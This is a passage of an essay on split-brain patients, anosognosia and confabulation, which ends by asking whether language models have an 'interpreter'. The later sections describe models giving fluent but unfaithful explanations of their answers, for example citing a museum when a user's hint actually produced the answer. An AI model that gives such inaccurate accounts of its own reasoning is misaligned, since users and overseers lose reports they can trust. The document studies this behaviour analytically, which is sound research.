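| L.J. | Cut completely | 26 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

B.T.'s success at the touch tasks surprised the researchers, because they had expected the rear fibres to carry only visual information. His brain may have reorganized in the six years after surgery, since some similar patients tested within six months had selective deficits. The remaining fibres may also help only if there are enough of them. V.P., who also had surviving fibres, still behaved in most respects like a patient with a complete cut.

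Bekir and colleagues take the other three patients' failures as evidence against Pinto's claim of unified control. But all three were tested within three years of surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had surgery decades before testing, as Discover reported. If patients take many years to learn cross-cueing, or to make better use of deep pathways, both sets of results could be right. Bekir's tasks also differed from Pinto's, and none tested whether a patient could point with either hand to a spot of light.

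For older patients, a surgeon's record of a complete cut is not enough to establish that no fibres survived. In the most important case, L.B., two of the first three MRI scans showed a "small patch of filmy substances" near the splenium, the part that B.T. kept, though the most recent scan showed a complete cut. If some fibres did survive, L.B.'s skill at naming digits may be weak evidence about patients without them. His hemispheres would still have communicated much less than B.T.'s, since he couldn't name a drawing of a common object unless he knew the options.

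P.S. also had his surgery before MRI was available. He couldn't name words flashed to his right hemisphere, so he had no remnant that worked as well as B.T.'s, though he could have had a smaller one that carried hints.

T.J. is a useful case because a scan confirmed that her cut was complete and she tried to explain one of her failures. She couldn't arrange four coloured blocks into even a simple square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced her explanation. However, she was explaining why she had failed at a task, not an action that her right hemisphere had begun. A vision problem is also a sensible guess for someone who suddenly can't copy a pattern.

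### Few patients, and unusual ones

Pinto said in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) that split-brain patients were "rapidly decreasing in numbers". Surgeons now rarely cut the whole callosum, so researchers keep studying the same patients, who differ from one another and from everyone else.

Many of the patients had been epileptic since childhood. L.B.'s seizures began at three and a half, and he had surgery at 13. A.A., another California patient, began having seizures at five and a half, but N.G.'s did not start until she was 18. A young brain can move language away from a damaged area, and Myers attributes the unusual right-hemisphere language of two of Gazzaniga's patients to early damage to the left hemisphere. P.S.'s early convulsions, which had a left-hemisphere focus, fit this explanation.

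LeDoux and colleagues cautioned against generalizing from P.S.'s right hemisphere, and the same caution applies to his left. If childhood seizures changed how his brain organized language, they may also have changed how he explained things.

J.W. was more typical until he began to name things that only his right hemisphere had seen. Seymour and colleagues tested him around that time and found that he still couldn't compare digits across the two sides. This suggests that his right hemisphere had learned to speak, rather than that his left hemisphere had started receiving the information. Either change would make his later explanations harder to interpret.

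The two sides also disagree about which patients are typical. Myers calls L.B. and N.G. the most representative of the disconnection, while Seymour and colleagues say that L.B. is not very representative. Damage to the smaller commissures doesn't explain why J.W.'s hemispheres seemed to share less than those of L.B. and N.G., because the surgeons left the anterior commissure intact in J.W. and cut it in the other two.

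### Which demonstrations survive

If a mood, a judgement of good or bad, and a rough category can all reach the speaking hemisphere, the patients would have some causal access to what their right hemispheres were doing, and several of their famous answers would not be pure invention.

Incomplete disconnection most weakens the evidence from trials that involve emotion. The man who laughed at a picture of a naked woman may have felt real amusement and been wrong only about what was funny, much as N.G. was wrong about where the taste of garlic came from. L.B. could have called himself antisocial because he sensed his own dislike of the pictures. The patient who drew a smiling face needed only a vague sense of cheerfulness to ask who would want a sad one. LeDoux and colleagues suspected that P.S.'s hemispheres could sense each other's feelings. He was calm on a day when they rated words alike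 and hard to manage on a day when they disagreed, though two days are too few to show a pattern.

J.W.'s bell is also doubtful, because a general idea of music or sound could have prompted his guess that he had heard one.

The shovel trial holds up better. If P.S.'s left hemisphere had received the idea of winter or cold, he should have explained the shovel by mentioning snow rather than chickens. But a vaguer impression of outdoor work would fit either explanation, and might even have made the chicken shed seem right. If his right hemisphere picked the shovel, he was still wrong about why, but the trial doesn't show that he knew nothing about the real reason. The man who said he was thirsty when he stood up is stronger evidence of that, because a vague sense of having received an instruction would have led him away from that explanation.

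The trial with the restrained patient doesn't rule out a vague hint either. The experimenters asked only for the word "boxer", and Myers's patients also failed to name things that they could partly describe when questioned further. Before the shovel trial, the experimenters could have shown P.S.'s right hemisphere a series of scenes and asked him aloud whether each was indoors or outdoors, warm or cold. If he had done no better than chance, we could be much more confident that his left hemisphere knew nothing about the snow scene.

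Leakage is less of a problem for the guessing and memory experiments, because shared information should usually make the hemispheres behave more alike. It is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between them. It could explain some of the similarities, so equal performance by both hemispheres would be weak evidence that each had the ability on its own.

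## Evidence from brain damage and from healthy people

Some people paralysed on one side of the body by a stroke insist that nothing is wrong. When they fail at a task that needs both hands, their excuses can be bizarre. One patient said, "My arm has a cold." This resembles P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed, but these patients have not had their corpus callosum cut. If there is an interpreter in the left hemisphere, its effects should appear in them and in healthy people who are mistaken about their own reasons.

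### Denying a paralysed arm

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two such patients in 1914 and named the condition anosognosia, from Greek words meaning a lack of knowledge of disease. Strokes in the right hemisphere had paralysed both patients' left limbs, and Babinski wondered whether damage on that side always caused the condition.

Denial of paralysis covers several different failures. In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Anne Aimola Davies, Rebekah White and Martin Davies distinguish failing to notice that the arm did not move, failing to admit that it is paralysed, and failing to see what the paralysis makes impossible. One 89-year-old woman rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten but insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided. The distinction matters because a patient who gets no signal that his arm stayed still is only reporting what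 he experienced, which doesn't require an interpreter.

Denial of paralysis also comes and goes. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* followed 29 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. They claimed to have moved the paralysed limb on 31 per cent of attempts to move one limb and on 50 per cent of attempts to move both. The second figure may be higher because the good limb really did move. But even then they made no such claim on half the attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a system that always invents an account when information is missing. The denial was gone within a week in 68 per cent of the patients.

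### Which side is damaged

Denial is more common after damage to the right hemisphere. This fits the idea of a left-hemisphere interpreter, because in most of these patients the hemisphere that supposedly produces explanations is undamaged.

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, compared right-sided and left-sided brain damage in 64 stroke patients. Of the 42 patients with right-sided damage, 12 (29 per cent) denied their weakness. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, count two of the 22 with left-sided damage (9 per cent). Two later accounts of the study contain errors in the numbers. Marinsek and colleagues give 44 patients with right-sided damage and 22 with left-sided damage, which makes 66. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* gives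 42 and 22, which add up to the original 64, but misprints the total as 62.

Even if the side of the damage made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 11 per cent of the time. The larger literature is more convincing. Bartolomeo (2017) cites a 2004 analysis in which 54 per cent of patients with right-sided damage denied their paralysis, compared with 9 per cent of those with left-sided damage.

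Patients' responses to failure are more informative than these counts. Marcel's team asked patients to estimate how many words they could produce in a minute and how many digits they could repeat, then tested them and asked again. Patients with left-sided damage overestimated more at first than those with right-sided damage, but also lowered their estimates more after trying. According to Marinsek and colleagues, only patients with right-sided damage still overestimated their ability at a physical task right after failing at it.

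However, Marcel's team asked patients how well they could do two-handed tasks, and how well the examiner could do them if he were in their condition. Some patients overrated their own ability but not the examiner's, so they could evidently work out what a paralysed person can't do. Their denial is therefore not explained by a general loss of reasoning or a general inability to reject a false idea.

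Researchers may also miss many cases of denial after left-sided damage, because the damage often takes away the language patients need to answer interview questions. Across the 25 studies that Simioni and colleagues review, researchers could not test 145 of 640 patients, mostly for this reason. In one study, an interview identified denial in two of 20 patients, while a test using drawings of actions identified it in 12 of 30.

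The Wada test allows a cleaner comparison because the anaesthetic also briefly weakens the opposite arm. Simioni and colleagues list four studies, led by Gilmore, Durkin, Lu and Dywan, that asked patients about this weakness. The table gives the percentage who were unaware of it.

| Study | Right hemisphere anaesthetized | Left hemisphere anaesthetized |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmore | 100% | 0% |
| Durkin | 94% | 86% |
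| Lu | 80% | 59% |
| Dywan | 66% | 66% |

Gilmore's result is the most striking, but it comes from eight patients, and later studies found much smaller differences or none. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, accepts that researchers may have underestimated denial after left-hemisphere damage but still thinks the right hemisphere matters more. Awareness of a paralysis does seem to depend more on the right hemisphere, though not on it alone.

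Some denial may also have emotional causes. Babinski noticed that several of his patients had dreaded paralysis for years before it happened. Gainotti mentions a man who became more aware of his paralysis after watching himself on video, and was so distressed that he tried to avoid further sessions. His denial may have protected him from something he partly knew.

Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, gives the interpreter a different role. She proposes that people become conscious of their own condition when information about it reaches the interpreter in the left hemisphere, and that right-sided damage blocks this information, which is why patients deny their paralysis. Daini says that this theory still needs testing. A small problem for it is that callosotomy should isolate the interpreter even more thoroughly, yet the woman in the 1940s who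 fought with her own left hand complained about it openly. The problem is small because she could see what the hand was doing.

### Cold water in the ear

Some patients go further and disown the limb. Marinsek and colleagues describe a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. When doctors ran cold water into her left ear, she recognized the arm as her own for up to two hours. *Remission of somatoparaphrenic delusion through vestibular stimulation* (Rusconi, 1991) reports that a stroke had damaged the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes of the patient's right hemisphere, and that the delusion lifted consistently during the treatment.

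Cold water in the ear moves the fluid in the balance organs, and the resulting signals activate areas on the opposite side of the brain (Miller, 2007). Water in the left ear therefore stimulates the right hemisphere. Marinsek and colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere normally rejects beliefs like this one, and that the cold water briefly restored this ability.

But the cold water may have restored the woman's feeling that the arm was hers. She would then have had nothing strange to explain, and her ability to reject bad explanations may not have changed. Doctors could test this by giving such a patient unrelated misleading stories before and during the treatment. If the cold water restores a general check on beliefs, she should also be better at rejecting those stories during the treatment.

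*Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* describes a second patient, who had damage to the left hemisphere and denied a paralysis on the right side. The same kind of treatment removed the denial, and Simioni and colleagues report that the effect lasted two days. The patient was ambidextrous and had only mild language problems despite a large injury, so functions may have been divided between the hemispheres in an unusual way. If not, the case suggests that stimulating a damaged hemisphere can help whichever side it is on.

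### A generator and a check

Patients like these supplied much of the evidence for Marinsek and colleagues' proposal that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right one checks them. The proposal changes what a confabulation is evidence for. Let g be the probability that a wrong explanation comes to mind and r the probability that the person rejects it. The probability that they say it aloud is then

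g × (1 − r).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong explanation comes to mind half the time and a healthy person rejects 90 per cent of them. That person says something false 5 per cent of the time. If they lose the ability to reject wrong explanations, the rate rises to 50 per cent, although they are no more inclined to explain than before. If they keep that ability but a wrong explanation comes to mind every time, the rate rises to only 10 per cent. A patient who confabulates constantly may therefore generate explanations normally but fail to reject the wrong ones.

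P.S. is a poor test of this idea. His right hemisphere might have rejected the chicken shed explanation because it is good at rejecting weak hypotheses, or just because it had seen the snow, and the operation cut his left hemisphere off from both that ability and that information. Stroke patients are a better test. Marinsek and colleagues describe an experiment by Brownell's group in which patients with right-hemisphere damage read pairs of sentences that made sense together, although one sentence was misleading on its own. The patients drew fewer correct conclusions than healthy people, especially when the misleading sentence came first. They had all the information in front of them, so they seem to have had trouble giving up a first idea.

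Research on delusions supports the same conclusion. According to *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere*, when deluded patients have visible brain damage, it is most often in the right hemisphere. The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues argue that a delusion requires two faults: an odd experience that calls for explanation, and a failure to reject the bad explanation that results. The woman who disowned her arm could have had both.

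On this account, split-brain patients ought to be at risk of delusions, since the left hemisphere is disconnected from the right. Yet they don't develop delusional disorders. Marinsek and colleagues reply that these patients lack the odd experience. I find that unconvincing for the first months after surgery, when a patient's left hand may undo what the right hand has just done, which is odd enough to need explaining. Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, does list delusional interpretations among the early effects of the operation, but gives no case counts, so this is limited evidence. Marinsek's team also suggest that the left hemisphere has some ability to check its own ideas, which is more plausible and makes the division of labour between the hemispheres less sharp.

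### Does Zambia have a flag?

The most vivid evidence for the proposal comes from Deglin and Kinsbourne's study of patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a seizure with an electric current. Treating one side of the head temporarily suppresses that hemisphere. Each patient answered the same logic problems before treatment, after the left hemisphere was suppressed, and after the right was suppressed.

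In one problem, the premises were that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state. With the right hemisphere suppressed, a patient answered, "Each state has a flag, Zambia has also." With the left suppressed, the same patient protested, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?" In general, patients relying on the left hemisphere followed the premises, even false ones, and answered faster and more confidently than before treatment. Those relying on the right based their answers on what they knew about the world, and sometimes refused to answer.

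The left hemisphere's answer about Zambia follows from the premises, so it was not made up. The right hemisphere's protest might show a respect for facts, or a failure to understand that the patient was supposed to accept the premises. If the left hemisphere actually produced the protest, the treatment had not shut that hemisphere down completely, and if the right hemisphere was speaking, these patients were unusual in having a right hemisphere that could speak. The experiment supports a difference in how the hemispheres reason, but it is much weaker evidence about how people explain what they have done.

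### Findings that do not fit

Marinsek and colleagues acknowledge the contrary evidence and consider two studies by Tsujii's group the strongest. Tsujii's group used magnetic pulses to disrupt the lower part of the left or right frontal lobe in healthy people, who then judged arguments in which logic and common knowledge disagreed. For example, "all mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk" is a valid argument, but people often reject it because they know that whales can't walk.

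Tsujii's group found that disrupting the right hemisphere made people rely more on real-world knowledge, while disrupting the left removed the influence of prior beliefs. This is roughly the reverse of what Deglin and Kinsbourne found, and it conflicts with the idea that the right hemisphere supports the use of real-world knowledge, since disrupting it should then make people rely on that knowledge less. Marinsek and colleagues suggest that the right frontal lobe may also suppress irrelevant information, including common knowledge when the task is purely logical, or that the pulses used to disrupt the brain may not have affected it as intended.

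Two imaging studies also fit the proposal poorly. Fugelsang and Dunbar found more activity in the left hemisphere when people saw evidence against a theory, although under the proposal the right hemisphere should handle such evidence. Vartanian and Goel found that activity in the lower right frontal lobe rose as the rules of an anagram task became looser, and took this as a sign that the right hemisphere helps to generate hypotheses. Marinsek's team reply that the first study may have recorded other kinds of reasoning, and that in the second the right hemisphere may have been monitoring progress or cutting off unpromising ideas.

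Each of these replies is reasonable, but if we accept them all, the right hemisphere can reject hypotheses, monitor, inhibit and ignore irrelevant facts, and it becomes difficult to name a result that would count against the theory. I would put more weight on the stroke patients who failed and did not revise their estimates than on the hemispheric theory meant to explain them.

### Watching magic in a scanner

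Brain scans let researchers look for the interpreter in healthy people. Parris and colleagues scanned volunteers while they watched magic tricks and two kinds of control video. The control videos started the same way as the tricks but ended with either an ordinary event or an unrelated surprise. Only the upper outer part of the left frontal lobe was more active during the tricks than during the controls. Parris's team thought this activity might reflect an attempt to work out how the trick was done.

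It might, but the same area could have been active because the volunteers were replaying the steps in their heads, silently putting them into words, or just noticing that something impossible had happened. Under the generate-and-evaluate proposal, the right hemisphere detects such conflicts, so it's odd that the magic tricks had no special effect there.

Marinsek and colleagues say a statistical problem also affects the vast majority of imaging studies, including those that report a difference between the hemispheres. Suppose activity in an area on the left is just significant, at p = 0.04, and activity in the matching area on the right just misses significance, at p = 0.06. A map of the significant areas will show only the left, though the two sides responded almost identically. Researchers have to compare the two sides directly to show that the left was more active. Even a real difference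 might only mean that the task was harder for the left hemisphere.

Left-sided activity alone does not establish a dedicated mechanism. A scan would also have to show an area that responds to explaining but not to equally difficult speaking, remembering or reasoning. The magic study did not include these comparisons, so it could not distinguish an interpreter from ordinary thought.

### Leaving a question open

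Goel thinks the right frontal lobe can leave a question open and may even create uncertainty where there was none. This differs from the check that Marinsek and colleagues describe. Goel's example in *Creative brains* (2014) is the architect Jørn Utzon, whose early sketches for the Sydney Opera House were too vague to commit him to a particular building. Goel also suggests that someone planning a dinner party with only the left frontal lobe would give much the same party as last time.

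Goel's group ran a similar test, asking patients with damage to one side of the brain to plan a trip to Italy. Those with right-sided damage made worse plans than the other patients and the healthy volunteers, and the team thought these patients had settled on concrete details too early. In another of the group's studies, patients with right-hemisphere damage could still draw simple conclusions, but they also drew conclusions when the information was incomplete.

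The two theories differ most clearly when the available information doesn't determine an answer. In Goel's example, where we know only that A is larger than both B and C, the statement "B is larger than C" contradicts nothing. A system that only looks for conflicts would accept it, while one that tolerates open questions would withhold it. P.S.'s remark about the shed was similar. To avoid making it, he needed to be willing to say that he didn't know, because the remark agreed with everything his left hemisphere had seen and a consistency check using the same evidence would have found no conflict.

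### Stockings and the right-hand end of the table

Healthy people, too, sometimes fail to say that they don't know. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and about 12 per cent the pair on the far left.

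When the experimenters asked for reasons, shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people consult their general beliefs about what makes someone like a pair of stockings. They supported this by asking outsiders what would influence a person in various experiments. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports, including the mistakes, as we would expect if people explain themselves using evidence that an outsider would also have.

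The stocking experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. About 21 of the 52 shoppers picked the right-hand pair, and about 13 would have done so if position had no effect. On the simplest assumption, position changed the choice of only about eight of those 21, and none of them could tell from a single choice whether they were among the eight. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right, and that the last pair may have seemed slightly better when they reached it. If so, shoppers who cited "the knit" gave a fair report of the immediate cause, and position was an indirect cause that nobody should expect them to notice.

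### Explaining a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a magic trick to avoid some of these problems in their 2005 study, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for the reason. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

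Participants noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they only suspected later, they detected at most 26 per cent. When they did not notice a swap, they usually explained why they preferred the face in their hand. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman in the photograph they had originally chosen wore none. Independent raters found that explanations of swapped and genuine choices were about equally confident, detailed and emotional.

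The experimenters could rule out the earrings as the reason for the choice without knowing the actual reason. An explanation such as a nice smile is harder to judge, because both women may have had one. The participants also made their mistake before they began explaining. Once someone accepts that the photograph is the one they picked, it is sensible to look for something attractive in it, and ordinary reasoning is enough to do that.

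The similarity between the two sets of explanations is more troubling because it suggests that people might also produce their reasons for genuine choices by looking at the photograph and asking themselves what is good about it. But people could also remember their real reasons on the genuine trials and guess only after a swap, and the raters might not notice the difference.

In a 2013 version of the experiment, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether people could gain better access to how they had made their choices. An interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had made some of their choices, and the participants then detected 80 per cent of the swaps. People apparently already had much of the information about the choice but hadn't used it to check the photograph or the reason they gave for preferring it.

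These participants had a working right hemisphere and an intact corpus callosum, so people can give a groundless reason and believe it without having disconnected hemispheres or brain damage. We can't tell from the experiments which hemisphere supplied the reason, because both were available throughout.

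## What could correspond to an interpreter in a language model

Language models also give fluent but wrong reasons for what they have just written. Researchers can stop, rerun and alter a model far more freely than a brain, so they have a better chance of finding out whether a model contains a dedicated system for generating explanations. But a model has no hemispheres, so what they should look for isn't obvious.

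### How a model answers and then explains

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the numbers using weights, which are fixed values learned in training. The changing numbers are called activations.

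In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position in the text use activations from earlier positions but not later ones. At the last position, the top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The tokens a model generates are therefore both its outputs and inputs to its later predictions, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out.

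If a user then asks "Why?", the model writes its self-explanation in the same way, with the same weights. At each step it can use the activations from every earlier position, including those where it produced the answer. The actual cause of the answer can therefore influence the explanation, which is what causal access requires. But the model may not use that information, because training favours text that resembles human writing or that people rate highly, and an explanation can meet both criteria without drawing on what caused the answer.

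Some causes of a model's answer are also hard for it to access when it explains that answer. A layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that same layer. If one of the last layers determines the answer, very few layers remain to turn that cause into words. The random choice of a token happens outside the network. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, and the software picks "no". The activations may contain reasons for leaning either way, but they contain no reason for the software's pick. A confident defence of "no" would then resemble the answers of the people who explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected.

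Even a correct explanation doesn't show causal access. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, discusses a model that correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had found that its computation passed through an internal representation of Texas, although the word didn't appear in the output. If someone asked the model to explain its answer, it could correctly say that Dallas is in Texas, but it could write this from general knowledge of geography, without using the activations that produced the answer.

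### Matching the parts

Šekrst compares a language model's activations to the silent right hemisphere and its written reasoning to the narrating left hemisphere. The activations guide what the model does, and the prompt doesn't specify them directly. For example, when a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can activate a representation of the rhyme word before writing the words that lead up to it.

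Matching a model's activations to the right hemisphere and its written text to the left is problematic because the activations also produce the text. P.S.'s right hemisphere could point to a shovel without help from his left, but the text depends entirely on the activations. It seems better to match the right hemisphere with the steps that produce the answer, and the left with the later steps that produce the explanation. Even then, both sets of steps use the same weights, whereas P.S. chose the shovel with one hemisphere and explained the choice with the other.

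In an ordinary conversation with a language model, nothing corresponds to the surgical cut between the hemispheres. In this respect, the model is less like P.S. than like a healthy person whose brain contains the relevant information but who may not use it. Training a separate model to describe another model's activations in words would more cleanly separate the system that acts from the one that explains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares such a system to Gazzaniga's interpreter.

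A model's answer corresponds well to the action that P.S. observed, because the answer becomes part of the model's input. A researcher can replace the answer with a different one before asking the model to explain it, much as Johansson and Hall's team swapped photographs.

Asking a model why it did something is also much like asking P.S., and a model trained to be helpful will tend to supply the reason that the question presupposes. But researchers could easily vary the wording and ask a model each version thousands of times, which nobody did with P.S.

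Much of the evidence Šekrst discusses concerns chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model generates before its answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because it is part of the input the model uses to produce it. Patient P.S. mentioned the chicken shed only after his hand had moved, so the remark can't have influenced his choice. A self-explanation generated after the answer is therefore the closer parallel to his remark.

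### One answer and three ways to ask about it

Suppose a user writes, "I keep reading about Turin. Which city is good for a weekend of museums?" The model answers "Turin", but would have answered "Vienna" without the first sentence. That sentence corresponds to the snow scene in the split-brain experiment. If the model gives the Egyptian Museum as its reason for choosing Turin, that explanation corresponds to the patient's remark about the chicken shed, because it is plausible but leaves out what changed the answer.

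The table shows three ways of asking for an explanation.

| Who explains | Text in view | Activations behind the answer | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | The whole conversation | Still stored, or rebuilt | A healthy person |
| The same model | The answer, without the user's first message | Replaced by different ones | P.S. |
| A different model | The whole conversation | Replaced by the other model's own | An onlooker |

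If the whole conversation is in the model's context, it makes little difference whether the software has stored the activations or deleted them. The weights are fixed and the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the same model rebuilds the same activations when it processes the text again, apart from tiny rounding differences. Asking the model a week later, even on another computer, therefore doesn't cut off access to the earlier activations the way split-brain surgery cuts off communication between the hemispheres. A person who reads the transcript of an old conversation, by contrast, doesn't get back the brain states they had at the time.

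The text has to be the same from the beginning. If the user pastes the transcript into a new chat under the words "Here is a conversation I had", every token in it has a different context, so the activations change.

In this condition, the model might correctly say that it chose Turin because the user had mentioned it. But it could have guessed this as an outsider would, because the remark is visible in the conversation. The model might instead cite the Egyptian Museum, even though the activations that produced the answer were available.

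Hiding the user's message comes much closer to split-brain surgery. The model then computes its activations for "Turin" from a text that hasn't mentioned the city before, so it has access to its answer but not to the remark that changed it. This separation is in one way cleaner than a callosotomy, which leaves pathways below the cortex intact. Information about the hidden message can leak only through the wording of the answer. An answer such as "Since you've been reading about it, Turin" would reveal the cause, rather like cross-cueing.

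In another way, the separation is less complete. If the model recommends Turin to almost everyone, the cause lies mainly in its weights, and hiding the message removes very little of that cause. An experimenter has to check that the hidden text changed the answer before treating its absence as a disconnection.

The different model serves as a control, like the outsiders whom Nisbett and Wilson asked to guess what influences people. If it explains the answer as accurately as the original model does, the original's accuracy is no evidence that it has access to the causes of its answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a related comparison, between models that learn to explain themselves and models that learn to explain each other. A more accurate explanation from the original model would be more interesting, but it might only mean that the original is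 better at predicting how models like itself usually behave.

A partial disconnection could also occur in everyday use. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the developer's software determines whether that text stays in the model's input when the user asks a follow-up question. If the software removes it, the model still has the user's original message, but it has to explain its answer without the reasoning that led to it. The activations at the answer also change, because the model first computed them with the reasoning in its input. This would differ from surgery because P.S.'s right hemisphere still knew about the snow and could have pointed to a picture of it, whereas no part of the model can recover the removed reasoning from the conversation.

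### Justifying an answer and explaining it

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a self-explanation is just the output of another run of the model. If the model has no access to the training data, weights or activations that produced its answer, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar proposes calling such text an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe, and argues that even "rationalisation" implies more introspection than a model is capable of. If so, comparing the model to the interpreter would also credit the model with too much introspection, though Sarkar doesn't discuss split-brain patients.

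This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the claim in the title. A model can't look up its training data or read its weights, but it can use activations from earlier in the same conversation. The argument therefore shows that self-explanations aren't guaranteed to be grounded, but some could be.

Another response is that people who ask "why?" rarely want to know about the mechanism. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, holds that they want reasons at the level of content, and that human thought seems to work in the same way. Sarkar concedes part of this, noting that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, yet their explanations are usually good enough. If a friend recommends Turin and cites the Egyptian Museum, most of us would be satisfied.

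The chicken shed was a good reason to choose a shovel, but it wasn't why P.S. chose one. A model can likewise show why its answer is good but fail to explain what produced it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a sensible standard for explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. An explanation must identify the causally important factors and how they led to the answer, but it needn't describe every calculation. By this standard, "You mentioned Turin" is a good explanation even though it doesn't describe activations, while citing the Egyptian Museum is a bad one because the museum isn't what led to the answer.

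Writers who compare models with split-brain patients differ greatly in how much weight they give the comparison. An early blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), mentions the patients mainly to argue for a better word for the false facts that models invent. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, suggests that models may show a "structural analog of confabulation". In the experiments, a model's changes to make computer programs run faster worked 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations were right only 41 per cent of the time. An important difference from P.S. is that the model was explaining computer hardware rather than why it had chosen a change.

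Šekrst considers the split-brain case structurally analogous to a model that follows a hint and then explains its answer without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, calling the interpreter a "speculative analogy" and warning readers against treating models as people. They draw the analogy because brains and transformers both do many things in parallel and then produce a single account in sequence. This is true of any parallel system that describes itself in sentences, whether or not it has a dedicated explainer.

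Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people make decisions by completing patterns, much as a language model does, and they use split-brain patients as evidence. On this view, P.S. was just continuing a story plausibly when he mentioned the chicken shed. If so, the comparison with language models counts against a dedicated interpreter in people, because their explanations would come from the same process as the rest of their speech.

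### Looking for a component that only explains

A model would have a dedicated explainer if some of its components were necessary for explaining its answers but not for producing them. Researchers could test this by disabling one group of components at a time and seeing which abilities the model lost, much as neurologists study the effects of strokes.

The test needs controls because explanations are usually longer than answers, so a component that the model needs for writing any connected prose would look like an explainer. The researchers would have to check that, with the component disabled, the model could still summarize an article and solve equally difficult problems. They should also ask it to explain eclipses and other people's choices. Gazzaniga's interpreter explains events of every kind, so disabling its counterpart should damage all of these explanations. If the model lost only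 the ability to explain its own answers, the component would be narrower than Gazzaniga's interpreter.

Failing to find such a component would be weak evidence that none exists. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that several circuits (groups of components that work together) can produce the same behaviour in one model. If a model had two circuits for explaining, disabling either might make no visible difference.

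No one seems to have run the full test on language models yet. In the closest study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictional characters. One character, for example, was choosing between washing machines and had hidden preferences about noise, price and three other features. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much each feature mattered. With enough training on the choices alone, it began to report the preferences accurately.

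Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They scored the similarity between the two patterns of contributions, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that didn't. In the inaccurate models, the weights that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers later than those that mattered most for reporting.

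Wrong reports went with a greater separation between acting and reporting, as we would expect from the split-brain comparison. But the study doesn't establish whether there is a dedicated explainer. The researchers scored only a small set of added weights, which they had trained on choices. If the original model already had a component for explaining, it would be among the weights they didn't score. The two tasks also required different kinds of output, a single letter for a choice and a list of numbers for a report, which may account for some of the separation.

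*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) looks more directly for separate circuits, but in models that classify images. These models explain their classifications with maps of which parts of a picture mattered, rather than in sentences. Each layer has several attention heads, units that each compute attention separately. The heads that mattered for classifying tended to matter for explaining too, with an average correlation of 0.49 in a smaller model and 0.90 in a larger one. The overlap was almost complete in the early layers and much lower in the last few. Overall, the overlap was about as high in models that had never learned to produce explanations, so learning to explain apparently reused what was already there.

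Another result from the same study points the other way. When the researchers added the weight changes from learning to explain to other classifiers, the maps improved and average accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 91.1 per cent. Changes to the last six of the twelve layers gave 84 per cent of the improvement on one measure, while changes to the first six gave none. This meets half of the criterion, because it shows that something can affect explaining and leave answering almost unchanged. However, when the researchers trained a model on maps shuffled between pictures, the resulting changes still gave 96 per cent of the improvement on that measure, though only 57 per cent on another, so much of what the model had learned may have been a general tendency to favour certain areas of a picture.

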